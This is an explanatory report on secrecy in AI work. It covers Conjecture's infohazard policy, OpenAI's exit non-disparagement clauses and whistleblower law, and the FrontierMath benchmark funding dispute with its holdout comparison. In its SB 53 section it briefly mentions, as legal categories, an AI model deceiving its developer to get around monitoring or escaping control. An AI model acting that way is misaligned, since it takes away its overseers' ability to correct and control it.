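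The leader of a new project first talks with an "infohazard coordinator", who at Conjecture was the chief executive, Connor Leahy. They discuss what the project covers, where information about it already exists, who knows about it and who should, and then choose its secrecy class. Anyone may ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy must justify a refusal. A project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret.

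The members of a secret project keep an access document that lists everyone who knows about the project and any facts they have agreed to share more widely. Where possible, they talk about the work instead of writing about it. Other employees should not know what the project is about or, ideally, how many secret projects there are. A member who wants to bring someone in asks the project leader and then gives the other members a chance to object. Leahy settles any disagreement and can veto a person everyone else wants.

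Conjecture kept these lists short because a secret is more likely to leak as more people know it. If each of n people independently keeps a secret with probability p, the chance that all of them keep it is pⁿ. For 30 people, that is about 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable.

Making a project less secret takes more agreement. Every member and the coordinator must consent before a secret project becomes private. To make private information public, every member must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. One member can therefore block a release. The more people know a secret, the harder it is to relax the rules about it, even though it is more likely to have leaked.

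Leahy also decides whether a leak was deliberate, and if it was, the company dismisses the person immediately. The policy applies to executives too, and if Leahy were the suspect, another executive would judge him. Everyone who knows the secret can see how the decision is made. Conjecture promised to treat honest mistakes differently, so that people would report them quickly.

Conjecture can't dismiss someone who has already left, but it asked current and future staff to sign a non-disclosure agreement that repeats the policy and binds them after they leave. The policy doesn't give the agreement's terms, such as how long it lasts or whether it forbids using a secret as well as revealing it. Omega.22, an anonymous group of critics, compared the policy with the corporate governance of OpenAI and Anthropic and wrote that it "has no legal force". They are right in that comparison, since a company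 can rewrite its own internal policy, but a signed contract can be enforceable even if the policy it repeats is not. Between organisations, Conjecture relied mostly on reputation, because alignment is a small field and people would remember who had leaked.

Conjecture later said that many people had voiced support for its policy, but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one. According to a statement quoted in the forum thread *What organizations other than Conjecture have…?*, Anthropic had a formal review for difficult cases. It weighed each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, but its procedure was less public than Conjecture's.

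### A rule for confidants

Alignment researchers often exchange ideas with people at other organisations without signing anything. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* (2023) proposes a rule for these conversations. An "exfohazard" is information that is harmless to the person who learns it but dangerous if widely known, such as an insight into making AI more capable.

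Suppose Alice tells Ben an idea that she considers dangerous, and Ben thinks it is obviously wrong. Under the proposed rule, he must not write a forum post refuting it, even though he sees no danger. Researchers have very different views about how AI could cause a disaster, and nobody knows whose is closest to the truth. If everyone felt free to repeat whatever seemed harmless to them, either the dangerous ideas would get out too, or researchers would confide only in people who already agreed with them.

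Without an exception, the rule would let anyone silence anyone else. The post gives the example of a stranger who announces that birds are an exfohazard and that you must never mention them again. The rule therefore lets Ben talk about the idea if he knew it before Alice told him, or if he later reaches it through his own research. Alice can safely tell him because, under this rule, hearing it from her makes him no more likely to spread it.

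One reader objected that a third researcher who considered Alice's work dangerous could then stop Ben from discussing it, even if Alice didn't mind. The author replied that only the person who told Ben matters, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The discussion produced a more exact rule, which says that if Ben would not have known the idea before time t without hearing it from someone who considered it dangerous, he must not tell anyone before t. So if he would have found it by himself a week later, he has to keep quiet for a week. The rule is clear in theory but hard to apply, because Ben himself has to estimate when he would otherwise have learned the idea, and he may badly want to share it at the time.

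In a footnote, the author concedes two further problems. Ben could use the idea directly to speed up his own AI research. It could also half-consciously influence his choice of research and lead him to the same idea again. He would then honestly believe he had found it independently and was free to share it. The author still considers Ben "mostly safe" to tell.

That may be true of a colleague who goes on doing safety research. It is less convincing if Ben leaves to build AI, because the rule limits only what he says. He could keep Alice's secret forever and still work full-time on the approach it showed to be promising. Irving had kept within similar limits at DeepMind. Ben also couldn't choose to forget what Alice told him, a point that became central to a public dispute in 2025.

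*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) recommends that AI companies store unpublished findings in private, time-stamped repositories. With such a record, Ben could prove what he knew before he spoke to Alice, but not why he took up a particular line of research afterwards.

### The price of keeping quiet

These rules also affect safety researchers elsewhere, who may repeat a closed group's work or spend years on an approach it has abandoned. Soares accepted that his policy would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems, and considered this a real drawback. The January 2023 forum post raised the possibility that researchers outside the big groups were becoming ineffective because they no longer knew what insiders knew. One suggestion was for safety groups to share results with independent researchers who accepted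 an NDA, limits on publishing and a sort of non-compete. The non-compete would address something secrecy rules don't, which is people using what they learned in a later job, but independent researchers would have to give up future jobs to read about current research.

Wasil and colleagues argue for caution because a group can publish a secret later but can't make it secret again once it is out. But a group that publishes later can't recover the lost time. Soares noted that the longer MIRI waited, the less time others would have to build on its results. If AI is advancing quickly, a safety result published five years late may be useless.

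Secrecy also means that nobody outside checks the work. Open publication lets other researchers find mistakes and repeat experiments, and Wasil and colleagues warn that secrecy may exclude people who could spot dangerous flaws.

Secrecy also makes a group less accountable. In *Conjecture internal infohazard policy*, the company said that some of its employees were certain to work on hazardous projects, because alignment research can produce insights into making AI more capable. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is only keeping such insights secret or also using them to its own advantage, because it publishes nothing in either case. Conjecture's main response was to publish its rules, which lets outsiders criticise them but not check whether anyone follows them. Evaluators such as METR, which works under confidentiality rules inside AI companies, later faced a similar problem.

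Some alignment researchers doubt that the secrets are worth these drawbacks. They argue that ideas that make AI more capable are hard to find, and that the field already has more ideas than it can test. Engineers ignore most of them until someone has strong evidence that they work. This is a good argument against hiding untested theory, which is most of what MIRI had, but a weaker one against hiding experimental results. If these researchers are right, departing staff probably matter more than leaked papers, because someone who has watched the experiments knows which ideas worked.

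### From Conjecture to Zyphra

Beren Millidge's career shows that these rules resolve little when someone moves to a capabilities venture. Millidge was Conjecture's head of research from September 2022 to May 2023, according to his CV. He led four full-time researchers and two interns, who worked mainly on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He then co-founded Apollo Research, a safety group that tests AI models for behaviour such as deception, with three others. He left after about two months "to start Zyphra", where he is chief scientist.

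Zyphra builds AI models, and Millidge calls it "an open superintelligence company". Its exact age is unclear, since Zyphra's *Building the future of AI* gives 2020 as the founding year and Millidge dates his own start there to July 2023. His publications from 2024 include papers on Zyphra's Zamba language models, a training dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a faster way to run models on long texts. Zyphra says it wants everyone to be free to own and shape their AI, because a small number of companies now control the most advanced systems. Someone who shares that view may think that open models make the world safer, whereas Conjecture's policy treats any advance in training as a hazard.

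Millidge joined Conjecture two months after the date on its policy, so he was among the future employees it planned to ask to sign an NDA. It is not publicly known whether he signed one, or on what terms. Nothing public suggests that he broke a promise to Conjecture or Apollo.

Conjecture's policy would forbid him to reveal secret or private information about its projects. It has no non-compete or cooling-off period, so the company had no say under it in where he worked next. If he had learned a secret training technique there, he could hardly have used it at Zyphra without telling the engineers who had to program it, which would have been a leak. But he could have used a general sense of which approaches were worth trying without telling anyone.

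The exception in the 2023 rule would also let Millidge discuss a great deal. He had a doctorate in machine learning and computational neuroscience and had written dozens of papers before joining Conjecture, many of them about how networks learn. Some of his work at Conjecture was also public, including research on breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The doubtful cases would be ideas he first encountered in a secret project and later worked out again at Zyphra. An outsider could not identify those, and if the author's footnote is right, Millidge might not be able to either.

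## Exit agreements and the right to speak, 2024

Conjecture told the public that it asked its staff to sign an NDA, but most people who left OpenAI in the years before May 2024 probably signed an agreement that forbade them even to mention that it existed. On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed its main terms in Vox. The agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose equity "likely worth millions of dollars", according to the lines Willison (2024) quoted on his blog that day.

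MIRI and Conjecture had tried to withhold information that could help someone build AI. OpenAI's exit agreement also restricted opinions, even those that revealed no secrets. Some of the people it affected wanted to use what they knew to warn others about AI. The difference between using such knowledge to warn people and using it to build AI came up in the 2025 dispute over Mechanize.

### What leavers signed

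OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule in her contract, and people in Silicon Valley think of vested equity as pay they have already received. But because OpenAI was a private company, an employee could usually sell her equity only at a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organised.

Under the founding documents of the company that held OpenAI employees' equity, departing employees would lose their vested equity unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A general release normally gives up the right to sue. Excerpts in the forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* show that OpenAI's release also required them not to make disparaging statements that would harm the company's reputation, not to interfere with its relationships with staff, suppliers and investors, and to keep the terms secret "now and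 forever". Anyone who broke these promises would owe OpenAI all the damages it might incur, with no upper limit.

The OpenAI exit letters that Piper obtained offered people something they had already earned, and some gave them only seven days to sign. When one person asked for another week to review the documents, a representative insisted on the deadline. Another departing employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his equity and instead threatened to shut him out of future tender offers, which would leave him no way to sell it.

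Suppose a former employee thinks OpenAI rushed the safety tests of a new model. An ordinary confidentiality agreement already stops her from describing what she saw inside the company. The non-disparagement clause in her exit agreement also stops her from criticizing the tests based on a published report. Because she can't mention the exit agreement, other people may take her silence to mean she has no complaints.

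It is hard to know how many people kept quiet because of the agreement. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, had signed it when she left OpenAI. She recalled assuming it could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and later legal advice suggested the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, thought suing a critic would have made OpenAI look extremely bad, so the effect depended on how restricted each person felt. But a clause can frighten people even if it would fail in court, because finding out would mean paying for a lawsuit. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, took the threat seriously and still refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

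### The company's reversal

Altman apologised the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Piper then published documents that made this hard to believe. In April 2023, Altman had signed the founding documents, which included terms for taking back equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling leavers that they must sign the release to keep their stake. Kwon admitted that the provision dated from 2019 and said that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. A signature on papers drafted by lawyers doesn't prove that an executive read every clause, but the company's representatives had been using these terms to pressure people that same spring.

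On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released people who had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

In some letters, OpenAI released people from the clause, while in others it said only that it did not intend to enforce the agreement. Barnes noted that changes to her agreement required a document signed by both parties, so she couldn't tell what legal force an email had. Another person, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received a letter that lifted the ban on criticism but still barred them from mentioning that the ban had existed, so they had to ask the company for permission to tell anyone.

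Piper was confident that the release was nonetheless wide. About half a dozen former employees she was already talking to all said OpenAI had released them. People who signed before 2019 didn't reliably get a letter, but those she knew of could get a release by asking. She believed that the exception for mutual clauses applied to Ilya Sutskever and probably to Anthropic's leaders. If she is right, some of the former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic may still be barred from criticising OpenAI.

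### Anthropic's own clauses

Anthropic had used secret non-disparagement terms too. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that he knew this from private information. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June, that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

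McCandlish also wrote that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that their agreement had clearly banned it. Anthropic later released that person from the whole agreement.

Someone who refused Anthropic's terms would lose severance, which is usually a few extra weeks' or months' pay, whereas someone who refused OpenAI's could lose years of earnings. A startup founder in the same discussion had templates from a leading law firm and a leading investor, and both included non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses, so Anthropic may just have used its lawyers' standard wording. But it started removing the terms only after OpenAI's caused a scandal, and it gave a public explanation only after Habryka's accusation.

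### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones signed anonymously. The signatories argued that as long as governments do not oversee AI companies effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower law offered little help, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

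They asked companies to accept four principles. A company would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested equity. It would set up an anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. It would let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

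William Saunders, one of the signatories, told Business Insider (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC*, 2024) that the principles grew out of OpenAI's NDAs and its firing of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth principle is the most demanding, since a company would have to tolerate a leak. The signatories agreed that staff should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed, but wanted staff to be free to go public until then. This gives companies a good reason to set up such a process, but disputes could still arise because the letter doesn't specify who decides whether the process is adequate.

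On 1 July one or more OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, about a formal complaint they had recently filed with it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to give up any government reward for whistleblowing, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024). They asked the SEC to investigate the old agreements and check OpenAI's efforts to correct them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). This was an easier case to make than the open letter's, because SEC rules already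 forbid companies to stop people from reporting to the agency.

The SEC would not tell Business Insider whether it had received a complaint. In a letter to Altman that August, Senator Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements. He also asked how often since 2023 employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. A low number of requests would not be reassuring, since employees who feared a refusal might never have asked.

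### Saying publicly whether one is free

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed that former OpenAI employees who were free to criticise the company say so in public, which would need no help from companies or governments. The idea came from "warrant canaries", statements some internet companies posted saying that the government had never forced them to hand over customers' data. A company could remove its statement if that changed, even if it was forbidden to mention the demand. Similarly, if Bob and Joe announce that they are free to criticise OpenAI and Alice doesn't, people have some reason to suspect that she is not free to do so.

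The post estimated that over 500 people might have signed OpenAI's agreement, of whom only five had publicly reported a release. It raised particular concern about people who had gone on to work in AI policy or safety testing, including Paul Christiano, then at the US AI Safety Institute, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. It did not establish whether either was still bound. The public can hardly trust someone to judge a company if that person may be under a secret legal duty not to criticise it. Geoffrey Irving, by then at the UK's AI Safety Institute, was also on the original list, but replied that he had left OpenAI before any of his equity vested and had never been under such an agreement.

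Warrant canaries work because the US government has little power to make anyone lie. One legal objection was that a private contract might be able to, so a company that knew about the canaries could write an NDA requiring people to say they weren't bound by one. That seems far-fetched, as OpenAI would have had to sue someone for refusing to lie.

A bigger problem is that people stay silent for many reasons. Hilton pointed out that most former employees don't want to criticise their old employer anyway, or to get involved in a public controversy. Suppose OpenAI had released 95% of the people who signed, and one in a hundred of those released had announced it, roughly the rate the post found. Alice's silence would then raise the chance that she is still bound from 5% to 5.05%. If nine in ten had announced it, her silence would raise the chance to about 34%. So the proposal works only if nearly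 everyone takes part, which is more realistic in a small group, such as the senior staff of evaluation organisations, than among 500 people across the industry.

Hilton also thought the post exaggerated the harm. People in policy and testing jobs already avoid attacking particular companies so as not to look partisan, and several of these jobs require them to give up their shares. Another commenter replied that an undisclosed reason to stay silent matters a great deal when such a person does feel compelled to speak out.

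Barnes had a more basic objection. In her experience, people kept quiet mainly for reasons that a canary does not reveal, rather than because of non-disparagement clauses. Ordinary confidentiality agreements covered anything they had seen inside a company, which is usually the most damaging material. AI companies also have informal power over critics, since they can be less keen to collaborate on research or make life harder for a critic's friends who still work there. And many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

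Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI in October 2024 supports her view. According to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, he led a team that advised on preparing for AGI and left partly because the company had increasingly limited what he could publish. OpenAI had dropped its exit clause by then, but the publishing limits applied to current staff. The company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his later work. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to.

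### Whistleblower law in December 2026

California has since passed a law on some of this, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives 1 January 2026 as its effective date. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full text, whose new whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a theft of a model's parameters that leads to someone's injury.

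A covered employee may report her company if she has reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the transparency act itself, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve an AI model helping to make a biological or similar weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

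A covered employee may warn the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate. The company may not punish her for this or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue, must also provide an anonymous internal process and give her monthly updates. The law does not protect warnings to journalists or the public, although the 2024 letter had called for such protection.

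Large developers must now, by law, publish a safety framework and follow it. This partly solves the problem of risks that broke no law, because an employee who sees her company ignore its framework can now report a legal violation. The voluntary policies of 2023 gave employees no such protection.

*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises the definition of a covered employee as far too narrow because it excludes contractors, outside auditors and most of a company's own staff. The bill once covered contractors, but amendments removed them, according to a document from the California State Assembly. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also blames late amendments for weakening the bill. Luskin's other criticism, that employees face too high a bar because critical safety incidents must involve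 terrible harm, is less convincing. The employee only has to be responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents, and one kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, doesn't require any injury. Employees outside the definition still have rights under an older California law, which protects people who report illegal acts but not those who report a danger that is legal.

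SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Once a covered employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI denied that the events were connected and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 would probably not help in a case like hers, because concerns about children using a product are very unlikely to meet its definition of catastrophic risk.

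Grassley introduced a stronger federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. According to Luskin, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who in good faith report a possible security vulnerability or violation involving AI, even if nobody has died. They could report it to regulators, law enforcement or Congress, or inside the company. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass and expand such protections. Any bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

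Congress could also weaken California's SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it. A House draft would block state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The final wording would determine how much of SB 53's whistleblower chapter survives.

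The European Union's AI Act extends the 2019 EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers former workers and contractors as well as current employees. They can report inside the company or to a public authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has its own channel for reports. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or immediately in some cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger. A contract cannot take these rights away. The European rules are broader than California's in these respects, but someone who reports a danger that doesn't involve a breach of the Act may have no protection.

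### A narrower promise

A safety group still has secrets to keep, such as withheld test questions and what it learns about a partner's unreleased model. It can protect these without copying OpenAI's agreement. The confidentiality term should list what is secret, make an exception for reporting danger, and leave people free to criticise. A short version might read:

> (1) You will not disclose unpublished test questions and answers or non-public information about partners' models, or use them outside your work here. This does not cover your general skills and knowledge, or anything that becomes public through no fault of yours. This duty ends three years after you leave. (2) You may report a serious danger to the public, or a breach of the law or of a published safety commitment, to our board, a regulator, a law-enforcement agency or a legislator. You need reasonable grounds but not our consent.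 You may share only the confidential information that the report needs. (3) You may criticise us, our partners and our funders in public, as long as you do not reveal information covered by clause 1. (4) You may show this agreement to anyone. We will not make pay or equity that you have earned depend on your signing anything further.

This is only an illustration, and a lawyer would need to adapt it to local law. Clause 1 forbids using secrets as well as revealing them, which the 2023 rule for confidants did not. Clause 2 allows less than the open letter because it doesn't let anyone give confidential information to the press. A group could allow that when officials have failed to act, as the European rules do, but AI companies might then refuse to let its staff test their unreleased models.

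A nonprofit also can't waive an AI company's rights, so if the company makes each tester sign its own NDA, that NDA needs the same exception for reporting danger. Otherwise an evaluator could have her employer's permission to warn a regulator and still face a lawsuit from the company whose model she tested. SB 53 would not protect her, because she doesn't work for the developer.

Ruth, the hypothetical evaluator, could sign all this and still found her company. It would be hard to prove that she had used a secret there, as it is in trade-secret suits, but she and the nonprofit could at least argue about it in public.

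## FrontierMath and agreements on the use of data, from late 2024

Some months after OpenAI released former staff from their exit agreements, it paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark made by Epoch AI, under a contract that kept OpenAI's name from the public. Contributors later objected that an AI company owned problems they had thought were private, and that its promise not to train on them was not in writing.

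### A private test with an unnamed sponsor

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the benchmark on 8 November as hundreds of original problems that would take specialists hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians helped to make it. Every problem had to be unpublished and have an answer that a program could check, such as a large whole number or a matrix, with less than a 1% chance of a lucky guess. Such problems also make good training tasks. None of the six leading models Epoch tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

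To prevent leaks, Epoch had its contributors sign NDAs and told them not to email problems or write them in online editors such as Overleaf. One of these contributors, a contractor, published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on LessWrong on 18 January 2025. The contractor believed that most contributors had expected the questions and answers to stay fully private, with only Epoch running the benchmark.

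On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, according to Fortune (2025). A few hours earlier, Epoch had added a sentence to the FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not mention that OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, and it did not write to its contractors about the funding. Most contractors could have learned of the funding only by rereading the paper or following the news.

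Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged in a reply to the contractor's post that Epoch had made a mistake. It had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, without naming the lab, and had told others nothing. Besiroglu, who left that spring to co-found Mechanize, wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funder, or the funder's access to the data, until around o3's launch. He said Epoch should have made openness with contributors "a non-negotiable part" of the deal.

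Epoch AI published the terms a few days later in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the statements and solutions, except that it would get only the statements for a planned holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

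In the same account, Epoch acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. This seems to contradict Besiroglu's reply, but both can be true if the contract barred Epoch only from naming OpenAI and from disclosing OpenAI's access to the data. The secrecy clause therefore explains only part of Epoch's silence. Epoch could have told every mathematician what it told some of them, so that anyone who didn't want to work for an AI company could decline.

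Epoch's statements about the holdout set were also confusing. Besiroglu wrote as if it already existed, but at about the same time Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing it. *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, by the economist Paul Romer, called the messages "muddled". This mattered because, without a holdout set, Epoch could not check OpenAI's 25% score by testing the model on problems whose answers the company lacked. Glazer said so, although he personally believed the score was legitimate.

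### A promise not to train

According to Besiroglu, Epoch had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the problems and solutions in training. Several readers told him to get it in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company complied. Another person replied that breaking a signed contract would expose OpenAI to more legal risk, for instance if a whistleblower came forward.

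OpenAI's public position came from Nat McAleese, a researcher there. As quoted in the LessWrong discussion, he wrote that OpenAI "did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3". This goes further than a promise not to train on the data, because it also rules out using the problems to choose between designs. But it covers only those two finished models and doesn't bind OpenAI in building later ones. McAleese also wrote that hard, uncontaminated benchmarks are extremely valuable. That gives OpenAI a selfish reason not to train on FrontierMath, since a company that trains on a test can no longer learn much from the score.

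Critics worried most about uses that the verbal promise did not cover. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* gives the example of a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. OpenAI could use FrontierMath's solutions to check that such a model worked, without training on them. It could also test many small experimental models on the problems and keep the designs that scored best. If only Epoch had held the problems, OpenAI could have occasionally submitted a finished model for scoring, which would have helped its research far less.

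Others doubted that the access was worth much. One pointed out that OpenAI already had a vast supply of hard problems. Another, who had explained the worry about experiments in detail, still thought FrontierMath did more good by informing the world than harm by speeding up AI.

A commenter reported that Epoch's job advertisements offered $300 to $1,000 per problem. At those rates, the fees for 300 problems would total $90,000 to $300,000, not counting the wages of Epoch's own staff. AI developers pay roughly the same rates for training tasks. OpenAI could easily have paid for a private set of problems, so its access to FrontierMath probably did little to speed up its work.

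The complaint about consent is stronger. The contractor noted that many people will work for less if they think they are helping a nonprofit, and that some would have refused to work for OpenAI at any price. Some contributors probably thought they were helping to warn the world about dangerous AI, though Epoch takes no position on whether AI progress is good. Epoch did not give them the facts they needed to judge whether that was true.

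### What the holdout showed

In April 2025 Epoch published its own test of o3, and the model scored lower than OpenAI had announced, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch suggested in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI might have given the model better tools or more computing power, or tested it on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later 290, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI had cheated.

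Comparing one model's scores on shared and withheld problems is more informative. If the model had memorised solutions, it should do much better on the shared ones. By 2026 OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the original set, and the solutions to 237 of them. Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch added in 2025, had 48 private problems. OpenAI had the statements and solutions for 28 of these, and Epoch withheld both for the other 20. These terms were stricter than those for the first holdout set, because OpenAI could read the questions in that set and might have hired someone to answer them.

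Epoch reported the comparison for two OpenAI models, in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

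On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro did ten percentage points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. With 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of a chance difference) is about 7.6 points, so a ten-point gap could plausibly be due to chance. Epoch AI also found that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant.

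A gap between scores on the shared and withheld problems would have to reach about 15 points to stand out, so the holdout set could reveal widespread memorisation but might miss a small advantage. It also cannot show whether OpenAI used the shared problems to choose between designs. A design that does well on those problems will probably do well on the withheld ones too, because it is better at mathematics.

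These scores predate a large correction. At the launch, second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Secrecy probably helped the errors persist, because outside mathematicians could not check the private problems.

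### Epoch's later terms

After the dispute, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists its larger clients, including OpenAI, and repeats a commitment to disclose any sponsorship or data-access agreement with industry. When Elon Musk's xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4, Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish the result however the model performed.

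In July 2026 Epoch launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of problems that no mathematician has solved. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns the set. Each problem has a verifier, a program that checks proposed answers, rather than an answer key that could leak. Anyone may buy access to the verifiers, though OpenAI was the only buyer at the launch. Contributors can now find out who has access before they agree to help. But a developer with a verifier can grade as many attempts as it likes, and could use those grades for reinforcement learning as well as testing.

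### What a data-use agreement contains

Data-use agreements normally restrict the party that receives the data, but in the FrontierMath deal OpenAI owned the data and the limits on sharing applied to Epoch. The only publicly known limit on OpenAI's use of the solutions it held was its verbal promise to Epoch, which OpenAI was paying.

Medical research has more developed agreements. The US health-privacy rule lets hospitals and insurers share a "limited data set", meaning patient records without names, telephone numbers or other direct identifiers, if the recipient signs a data-use agreement. Section 164.514(e) of the federal health regulations lists the required terms (eCFR, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, also requires researchers to apply for access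 to a large store of human genetic data.

Such an agreement first sets the permitted purpose. Under the health rule, recipients may use a limited data set only for research, public health or health-care operations, and the agreement must state which uses it allows. NIH's *Genomic Data User Code of Conduct* is stricter and limits researchers to the project described in their approved request. An agreement for a benchmark could let a company test finished models but forbid it to train on the problems or, as critics of OpenAI's promise wanted, to use them to compare experimental designs.

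The agreement also establishes who may use the data. The parties to an NIH agreement are the lead researcher, her institution and NIH, and an authorised official signs for the institution. Universities may add their own checks. Virginia Tech's *Accessing NIH Controlled-Access Datasets* tells every member of a research team to complete security training and sign a separate user agreement. If data leak, investigators can start with the list of people who were allowed to use them.

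A ban on onward sharing stops the data from reaching people who never agreed to the terms. Under the health rule, a recipient must make sure that any agent it gives the data to accepts the same restrictions. dbGaP's *Best Practices Requirements*, the security rules for NIH's main genetic database, bar researchers from passing data to anyone their approved request doesn't cover and require collaborators at another institution to have their own certification. An AI developer would need a similar term for outside contractors who write training tasks or grade a model's answers.

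For security, the health rule requires only "appropriate safeguards". The NIH database's more specific rules require the lead researcher to track every copy or extract. Without such records, nobody can be sure later that all the copies have been deleted.

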